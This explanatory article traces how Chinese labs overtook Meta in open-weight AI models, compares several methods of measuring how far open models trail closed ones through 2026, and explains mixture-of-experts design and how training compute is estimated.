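# How Chinese Labs Came to Lead in Open-Weight AI Models

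## What open-weight models are, and how the lead passed from Meta to Chinese labs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. The best-known AI systems, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are closed, meaning their developers keep the parameters private and sell access. Meta, the owner of Facebook, made open-weight language models popular in 2023 with its Llama family. Through that year and most of 2024, Meta and the French company Mistral released most of the notable ones. Chinese firms overtook them during 2025, but the best closed American models have stayed ahead of all open-weight models, including the Chinese ones.

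### Weights, tokens and degrees of openness

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts those numbers, until the model can predict text and then generate it, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explained in July 2026. The model processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To answer a question, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during this process, so the developer pays the very large expense of training once, while each answer takes a little more computing. Anyone with a copy of the weights can generate answers on their own machines without having to train the model.

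People reach a closed model through an app or an API, which lets software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. The developer sets the price and can change or withdraw the model. Most developers of open-weight models sell access in the same way, but a customer can instead run its own copy, which keeps its data on its own machines, or pay a hosting provider, a firm that runs published weights and sells access to them. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on its own data. The hardware needed depends on the model's size. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), puts the smallest variants at around a billion parameters, small enough to run on a smartphone, and the largest at a trillion. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes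 up about a terabyte, and running it requires a server with several AI chips.

A model can be open-weight without being open source. In *Open Language Models*, taught at Harvard, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) defines an open-source model as one that also comes with its training data and code, so that outsiders can replicate it. A few research groups release models this way, including the Allen Institute for AI with its Olmo models, which Lambert helped build, and the nonprofit EleutherAI, which did so with its Pythia models. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with much of the data released but not all of it. The well-known Chinese models are open-weight only. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish weights, code for running them and a technical report on how they built the model, but they don't release their training data. This is common among open releases. The Firefox maker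 Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

The missing training data matters to anyone who wants to know what a model learned and from where. "We might not know what's in there," the Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American. People often call these models "open source" anyway. People's Daily acknowledged in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that the term, applied to AI, mostly means open weights, and that is nearly always what it means in a headline about a Chinese "open-source" model.

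### From Llama to DeepSeek

Two events in late 2022 spurred China's AI industry. In October, the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and in November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, and labs hurried to build their own models. Meta released Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July, and many Chinese developers used these models as a starting point.

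Some developers who built on Llama took Meta's weights and trained them further on Chinese text. Others borrowed only the architecture, the arrangement of computations that use the weights, and trained new weights from scratch. This difference was central to the best-known dispute of the period, over Yi, a model from Kai-Fu Lee's Beijing startup 01.AI. In November 2023 a developer on Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight models are available for download, noticed that Yi had exactly Llama's structure with two of its tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) renamed, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023). The company admitted an "oversight" and agreed to change the names, as reported in South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*.

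EleutherAI later argued that 01.AI depended on Meta much less than the affair suggested. Llama 2's architecture differed from the original 2017 Transformer only in ways that were already public and that Meta had not invented. Language models differ mainly because of their training data, and 01.AI had assembled its own, in English and Chinese. The technical argument is convincing. But EleutherAI also explained that the Hugging Face user wanted the names changed because other developers' software used Llama's names by default, which shows that Meta's model was the standard for such tools in 2023.

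Llama 2 was still weak beside the closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks, setting the best result of each period to 100. Llama 2's largest version scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the gap was much smaller, with DeepSeek-V3 scoring 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI had released that May.

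Two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did the most to bring about the change. Alibaba, the e-commerce group and China's leading cloud provider, launched its first Qwen model in April 2023, followed by Qwen2 in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 that September. Qwen is a large family of models in many sizes. Developers build them into their own products, and Alibaba can earn money from the cloud computing those products use. DeepSeek is a much smaller company, a research lab in Hangzhou that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun out and still finances. Specialists had been following it since at least May 2024, when it released DeepSeek-V2, but few other people had heard of it when V3 appeared on December 26.

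DeepSeek-R1 followed on January 20, 2025. It was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, and it was particularly good at mathematics. Investors had assumed that AI this capable required American-scale budgets and chips. A week later Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, lost more market value in one day than any company in the history of the US stock market. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users chose R1 and V3 because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for many jobs, though neither was the best model for every purpose.

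R1 also shows how mixed the origins of these models had become. Alongside the full 671-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek released smaller ones that it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's reasoning. The Llama versions were therefore Meta's models with further training by DeepSeek.

### The field widens

Other Chinese firms reacted to R1 within months. Baidu, the search company, whose chief executive had been among China's most prominent defenders of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Between February and July Moonshot also moved from a mostly closed approach to open release, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment*. Three startups became regular rivals to DeepSeek and Alibaba:

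- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, counts Alibaba and Tencent among its investors. Its Kimi K2, released on July 11, 2025, has a trillion parameters and specializes in writing code and using software tools.
- Z.ai, also in Beijing and formerly called Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and has state investors as well as Alibaba and Tencent. It released GLM-4.5, a generalist model, on July 28, 2025, and listed its shares at the start of 2026.
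- MiniMax, which like Z.ai announced plans for a stock market listing after its releases of late 2025, brought out its M1 model in June 2025 and M2 later in the year. It has concentrated on coding and office work.

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) recalled that many people greeted Kimi K2 as "another DeepSeek moment". A second such moment mattered because it meant that China's position no longer depended on one unusual company. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, which became the strongest American open-weight family. In September Qwen passed Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face.

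In Chatbot Arena's ranking of December 4, 2025, 22 open-weight releases from five Chinese labs placed above the best American one, gpt-oss-120b. The only other non-Chinese model in the open-weight top 25 was Mistral's, and no Llama model made the list. Meinhardt and colleagues reported the count of 22, which is the figure people quote most often for the Chinese lead. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes, more than five million in total, to calculate Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

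The count is accurate, but it makes the Chinese lead look larger than it was. Eight of the 22 releases are from Alibaba, seven from DeepSeek, three each from Moonshot and Z.ai, and one from the food-delivery company Meituan. Several are variants of a single model. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, appears twice, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and switched off. The highest-rated, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, was 74 points above gpt-oss-120b, which under the usual Elo formula means that voters would prefer its answer about 60 percent of the time. The same table lists scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of ability and doesn't use votes. Only three of the 22 Chinese releases beat gpt-oss-120b's score of 59 on that index, with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking well ahead at 66. Chinese models therefore led on both measures, but their lead was much narrower on the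 tests. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game leaderboards like Chatbot Arena.

### The Lunar New Year releases of 2026

According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), Chinese technology companies treat the Lunar New Year as a launch deadline because products released just before it get attention while people are at home on their phones. R1 had benefited from that timing in 2025. In 2026 the holiday began on February 17, and DeepSeek was rumored to be releasing its V4 model before then, so the other labs hurried to release theirs first.

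Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on January 26. It was the company's first flagship trained on images and text together from the start. It could write the code for a working website from a video of one, and divide a job among several copies of itself in parallel. Z.ai's GLM-5 first appeared anonymously as Pony Alpha, which impressed programmers for days and prompted much guessing about who had made it before Z.ai was revealed as its developer on February 12, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, and Z.ai aimed it at long software projects that a model plans, carries out and corrects by itself. MiniMax released M2.5 the same day, promoting it for coding and for producing finished Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Alibaba followed on Lunar New Year's Eve with Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model that also handles both images and text.

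GLM-5 displaced Moonshot's weeks-old Kimi K2.5 at the top of Artificial Analysis's open-weight ranking, Huang and Yang reported for Bloomberg in *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt AI model race ahead of Chinese New Year*. Kimi K2.5 dropped to second and Qwen3.5 entered in third, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026). DeepSeek, the company everyone had been trying to beat, released nothing, and by February 18 users had found only signs of a test version in its chatbot. But Z.ai had built GLM-5 with several of DeepSeek's published design choices, including its method for reducing the computation needed to process long texts. Three years earlier, a Chinese startup that wanted to borrow a proven design would have turned to Meta's Llama.

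Headlines about these releases tended to merge the claim that Chinese open-weight models lead American open-weight models with the claim that Chinese models lead the world. Even the Stanford brief blurs the two. Its opening summary says Chinese models appear to have "caught up or even pulled ahead of their global counterparts", but its own account of Chatbot Arena puts closed models from Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI slightly ahead of the best Chinese entries, by margins small enough for the site to call it a tie. The American lead is clearer on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, where every model to hold first place since 2023 had come from the United States, as reported in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Z.ai's own press release for GLM-5 claimed less than much of the coverage did. According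 to a news story carried by 97.9 WEVE, the company described its model as approaching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding and beating Google's Gemini 3 Pro on some tests. Closed models were also advancing, with new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the same few weeks.

Readers can easily mistake "China leads in open models" for "China leads" because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Comparing the two countries' best models therefore also means comparing open models with closed ones. The order had not changed by December 3, 2026, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), placed Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of both Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model.

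## How the lead is measured

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide because researchers use different tests and calculate the lag differently. Nearly all of them agree with Raschka that closed models are ahead.

### Counting back from a score

Raschka's comparison of December 3, 2026, for example, starts with the day a developer published a model's weights and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag at release is the number of days between the two.

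Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October to track models over time on one scale. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level on September 1. The lag is counted from September 1 to the current date, so it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then drops and starts growing again. By December 3 it was 93 days, although neither model had changed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mistakenly gave 93 days as the time Kimi took to catch up, which includes the 29 days after its weights were published.

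Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on the same index, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before December 3. That puts the best American open-weight model about three months behind the best Chinese one. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. No open-weight model has reached that score yet, so Fable 5.2's lead can't yet be measured in days.

The figure also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, twelve days before it published the weights. For a customer willing to use Moonshot's API, the lag was 52 days.

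At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71. R1, which frightened investors in January 2025, was therefore further behind than Meta's best model had been six months earlier. But R1 was matching a new kind of closed model, the reasoning model, and OpenAI had released its first one in September 2024.

A comparison over several years needs a common scale, because models outgrow benchmarks and testers replace them. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index is an estimate based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a similar method, which Epoch AI uses for its own index. In its basic form, it assumes that

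expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the points. Researchers fit all these values together, using every result they have. Two models can then share a scale without having taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary, which is one reason for converting gaps into days or months.

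### Epoch's average, and where things stood in February 2026

Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag at release, when it is smallest. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, including the weeks between releases. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and looked back for the most recent day on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

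The measured lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5 percent of these samples, so it could count even with a lower estimated score. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, which is closer to what most people mean by catching up, the average lag rose to six months.

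Eight points is about the distance from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If that relationship still held in 2026, closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

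For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The gap therefore grew slightly while many commentators were saying that it had almost closed.

Epoch's table also allows a comparison of the models available at the end of February 2026, just after the Lunar New Year releases:

| Model | Developer | Weights | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
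| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Closed | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | 155.3 | 152.4–163.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Open | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Open | 146.6 | 143.9–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Open | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 7.4 points above gpt-oss-120b and 7.1 below Claude Opus 4.6, which put it about halfway between the best American open-weight model and the closed frontier. GPT-5 had passed Kimi's score in August 2025, almost six months before Kimi came out. OpenAI's o3-mini had passed gpt-oss-120b's score by the end of January 2025, so American open-weight models were at least a year behind closed ones. No other American open-weight model had beaten gpt-oss-120b on Epoch's index by then. Google's Gemma 4 came out only in April, and Epoch lists it without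 a score.

The models' uncertainty ranges overlap, but their order is more certain than the overlap suggests because much of the error affects all the models together, so Epoch compares them within each resample. The order among the Chinese models is less certain. Kimi was 1.6 points ahead of GLM-5 on Epoch's index but behind it on Artificial Analysis's.

### Public and private benchmarks

Anyone can download the tasks of a public benchmark, including the developers whose models it tests, while the owner of a private benchmark withholds them. Ihle (2026), who runs a private benchmark called WeirdML, analyzed nine public benchmarks and eight private ones separately. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

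Ihle measures the lag without a combined index, using a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months, or 130 days. Raschka found the same lag for R1 with an entirely different measure. Ihle assigns each lag to the date the open-weight model arrived, so that thresholds no open-weight model has crossed yet don't distort the comparison between past and present.

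One weakness of the method is that few benchmarks test every important model. If the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first was never tested, the measured lag is too long. The method also requires judging whether each of the roughly 110 data points is plausible. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgments, and the human researchers overruled it in several cases where they thought it had been too cautious about accepting a point.

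METR's results fit the longer estimate. METR found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. That was roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

The US government also tests models, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on nearly all of 19 benchmarks. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that its makers keep partly private. DeepSeek's model scored 46 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63 and GPT-5.5 scored 79. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, so the two newest models were 33 points apart on this test. But scores on ARC-AGI-2 were rising fast. Closed models had been scoring in the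 forties only five months earlier, so by Ihle's method the highest thresholds V4 Pro crossed would show a lag of about five months.

The makers of ARC-AGI-2 measured higher scores than CAISI did for both American models, about 69 and 85 percent. Comparing those scores with CAISI's score for DeepSeek would have made the gap look bigger than either tester found.

### Is the gap closing?

In Ihle's data, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and grew after that on both public and private benchmarks. SemiAnalysis concluded in August 2026 that open-weight models were catching up twice as fast in each new era.

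Its analysts divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because tests that separated models in 2023 are now far too easy. For each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it. The first era began with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Llama 3.1 405B overtook in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI started selling it. The second began with o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched after 8.5 months. The third is the era of agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. It began with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months.

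Three eras are not much to base a trend on, and the last figure depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to beat it. With GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the catch-up time fell by about 30 percent between the second and third eras instead of halving.

SemiAnalysis also measured something different from Ihle. The time it takes to match the first model of an era shows how quickly other labs can reproduce a breakthrough, but closed labs release better models in the meantime. When the updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI's much better o3 had already been out for a month. According to SemiAnalysis, the average interval between major closed releases was 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by those intervals gives about 2.4 closed releases in the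 first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Open-weight labs were catching up in fewer months, but they were still two or three closed releases behind.

The trend also depends on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker based on Artificial Analysis's scores, shows the gap shrinking from its widest point, 9.8 months at the release of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. Ihle's narrowest gap came with R1, one month after V3. A trend line is therefore likely to fall if it starts with V3 and rise if it starts with R1.

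The largest source of disagreement is the choice of benchmarks. Open-weight models took 130 days to catch up with o1-preview on Raschka's index and 8.5 months on SemiAnalysis's tests. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, no open-weight model had caught up after eleven months.

In June 2026, Doubleword's company blog post *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend in a single Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero around December 3, 2026. On that date, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days. *Prediction*'s author didn't trust the forecast, so he or she repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months, while the lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two.

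This explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The four benchmarks SemiAnalysis chose for the third era cover programming, web research and office tasks done with tools, the kind of work Chinese labs have concentrated on. Ihle's set includes mathematics, visual puzzles and trick questions. The evidence that the gap is closing is strong for coding and weak for most other areas. In cybersecurity, for instance, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

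### Why private tests show a longer lag

Chinese labs may train their models for the public tests, which wouldn't require cheating. Test questions spread across the internet and end up in training data, and a lab can also build practice exercises that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, which SemiAnalysis says is easy. Closed labs can do the same, so this explains the difference only if Chinese labs do it more. Epoch considers that plausible. Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, presumes that Chinese labs focus "slightly more on benchmarks" because they want people to see them as close behind the American leaders, but he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to that alone.

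Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026. Private or held-out tests made up 60 percent of the total, a majority for the first time. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one widened overnight from 3 points to 12. The release was close to an experiment on how the choice of tests affects the measured gap.

The new index also tests different subjects, which complicates the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a 15 percent weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, a public set of scientific research tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 38.1 percent on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 63.3 percent, according to Moonshot's own comparison, which Franzen (2026) reproduced in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. That difference accounts for almost 4 points on the index, about a third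 of the new gap. The wider gap therefore partly reflects a weakness in science that is unrelated to secrecy.

The new index also includes a private test on which open-weight models do well. FrontierCode 2.0 consists of 132 programming tasks from real open-source projects, each graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. If Chinese models' coding scores came mainly from practice on public tests, the models should have done poorly on a new private one.

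The improvement from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro suggests both training aimed at particular kinds of test and gains that extend beyond them. In three months Moonshot raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of command-line work, from 13 to 67 percent. Its score rose only from 47 to 52 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, and from 23 to 25 percent on the physics test CritPt. Moonshot had clearly trained hard for command-line work. But Kimi's score also rose from 58 to 73 percent on AutomationBench-AA, whose business-software tasks Artificial Analysis keeps private, so a good part of the training carried over to tasks the model had not seen.

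Faulty hosting could also lengthen the lag, particularly on private tests. The owner of a private benchmark can't send the tasks to a Chinese developer's API without revealing them, so Epoch, METR and Ihle run the models through hosting providers that promise to keep no data. These providers sometimes set a model up badly, which makes its answers slightly worse without anyone noticing. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. It can't explain the 12-point gap in October, though. Kimi's weights were not out yet, so Artificial Analysis must have tested it on Moonshot's own service.

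Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and other closed labs could have seen ARC puzzles that testers sent through the labs' APIs. If this access helped closed models cross thresholds early, it made the open-weight lag look longer than it was.

Ihle points to a statistical bias in the same direction. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, and benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early. This bias affects public benchmarks too, so it can't account for much of the difference between the two kinds of benchmark.

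Unreleased models have the opposite effect, making every estimate in this section too short as a measure of the closed labs' in-house lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to SemiAnalysis, which also estimates that Anthropic may have finished its Mythos model 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5, Ergo was 289 days behind Anthropic's private frontier when it came out, rather than 175 days behind the public one. Open-weight labs also hold models back, but usually for less time. The closed labs' delays were at least as long in 2023, so they don't explain why catch-up times have fallen.

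The estimate of eight to ten months may be somewhat too long because of the hosting, access and first-crosser problems. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of a twofold difference, especially since it also appears in METR's tests and WeirdML. The lag is likely to be nearer the short end of the range for ordinary programming and nearer the long end for unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### How Kimi came second in October 2026

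On October 23, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, and that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever come so close to the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth of 215 models, as did Franzen. Whether second or fourth, it was ahead of GPT-6 Astra, then one of OpenAI's best models.

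A model can rank high and still be two months behind, because a ranking shows how many models are ahead but not how long ago they got there. Kimi's score of 55 was close to Claude Fable 5.1's 53 on the same index, and the two were also level in Raschka's figures. Fable 5.1 dated from September 1, and only a handful of closed models had passed it by late October, so any model that matched it would rank near the top.

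Kimi's position also depended on the version of the index. Four days later, version 5 replaced version 4.3.2:

| Model | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

The revision moved Kimi from 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 behind, though neither model had changed. It removed GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work on which Kimi almost tied with Opus 5.5, and the replacements gave more weight to scientific work, where Kimi was far behind. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places and Gemini 4 Argon took sixth, so Kimi ranked seventh at best.

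Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 57 in July and came third. By October the same model's score had fallen to 44, after Artificial Analysis replaced two of the tests with harder or private ones. Terminal-Bench 4.0 replaced version 2.1, and AutomationBench-AA replaced a simulated banking task. SemiAnalysis had used both of the older tests to measure the third era. Raschka (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions for this reason, and used the Progress Index for his timeline.

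Each version of the index averages about ten tests using weights that someone chose, so no version is the correct one. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that such a number "compresses far too many error bars, stories, and weaknesses into one metric". On version 4.3.2's tests, Kimi beat Opus 5.5 at automating business software (73 percent to 70) and at answering questions about long professional documents (31 to 26), but lost on Humanity's Last Exam (52 to 61).

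In October, nobody could download Kimi K3.1 Pro yet. The best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, each scored 32 on version 5, 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which scored 36. The 12-point gap that Artificial Analysis announced did not apply to a model people could download until November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

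## How the models are built with limited computing power

As far as outsiders can estimate, the Chinese labs came within months of the best closed models using far less computing power than the leading American companies. According to their technical reports, the models use only a small part of their network to process each token and refer back to only a small part of the preceding text. Much of the later training consists of tasks that a computer can grade. The labs publish these methods along with the weights, so when one lab finds a way to use less computing power, the others soon adopt it.

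### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers, and most layers have two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In a dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, every token uses every parameter. In a mixture of experts, the developer replaces the large feed-forward network in a layer with many small ones, called experts, and each token goes through only a few of them.

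The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the version that DeepSeek has built on since. V3 has 61 layers. All but the first three contain 256 routed experts, which each receive some of the tokens, and one shared expert, which processes all of them. A token arrives as a vector u, a list of 7,168 numbers, and the layer handles it in four steps:

1. The router has a learned vector eᵢ for each routed expert. It computes a score sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ), which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the better the two vectors match.
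2. It chooses the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of those eight scores by their sum, which gives weights gᵢ that add up to 1. An expert that scored 0.9 counts three times as much as one that scored 0.3.
4. The layer adds the original vector, the shared expert's output and the eight weighted outputs: u + shared(u) + Σ gᵢ · expertᵢ(u).

Nearly all of V3's parameters are in the experts. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, arranged in three grids of 7,168 by 2,048. With 257 experts in each of 58 layers, the experts account for about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The model uses nine experts per layer to process each token, or about 23 billion parameters in all. Attention and the remaining parts bring the active parameters to 37 billion.

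The later reports, *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026), describe models of the same type:

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
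| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Llama 3.1 405B has eleven times as many active parameters as V3, so it needs about eleven times as much arithmetic per token. In DeepSeek's own tests of both models before fine-tuning, V3 still scored higher on most benchmarks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, it scored 62 percent to Llama's 49. Llama scored higher on some reading-comprehension tests.

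A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic for each token but not the memory, because the next token may use any of the experts and the server has to hold them all. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips with fast links between them (Kimi, 2026).

The design also works poorly if the router sends most tokens to a few experts. The chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias bᵢ and had the router choose the eight experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underused one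 by the same amount. The weights gᵢ still come from the original scores, so the bias changes which experts process a token but not how much weight each one's output receives.

DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a pair of models with 229 billion parameters. The model with the bias solved 46 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 40 percent for the one with the penalty, but did slightly worse on a general knowledge test. Further experiments on small models suggested that the penalty did harm because it forced the load to be even within each text. When DeepSeek applied the penalty to large batches of text instead, it worked as well as the bias. So the bias is convenient but probably not essential. In K3, which picks 16 of 896 experts, Moonshot has since replaced the bias with a method that calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores.

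### What a training run costs

Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For DeepSeek-V3, that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

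The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but it is good enough to compare models:

| Model | Training tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
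| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Training V4-Flash took about three quarters of the compute used for V3. Even before fine-tuning, V4-Flash outscored V3.2, an improved descendant of V3, on most of the tests in *DeepSeek-V4*, though it lost on competition mathematics and one of the two programming tests. DeepSeek ran these tests itself. If they are fair, sixteen months of improvements in data and design more than made up for using a quarter less compute.

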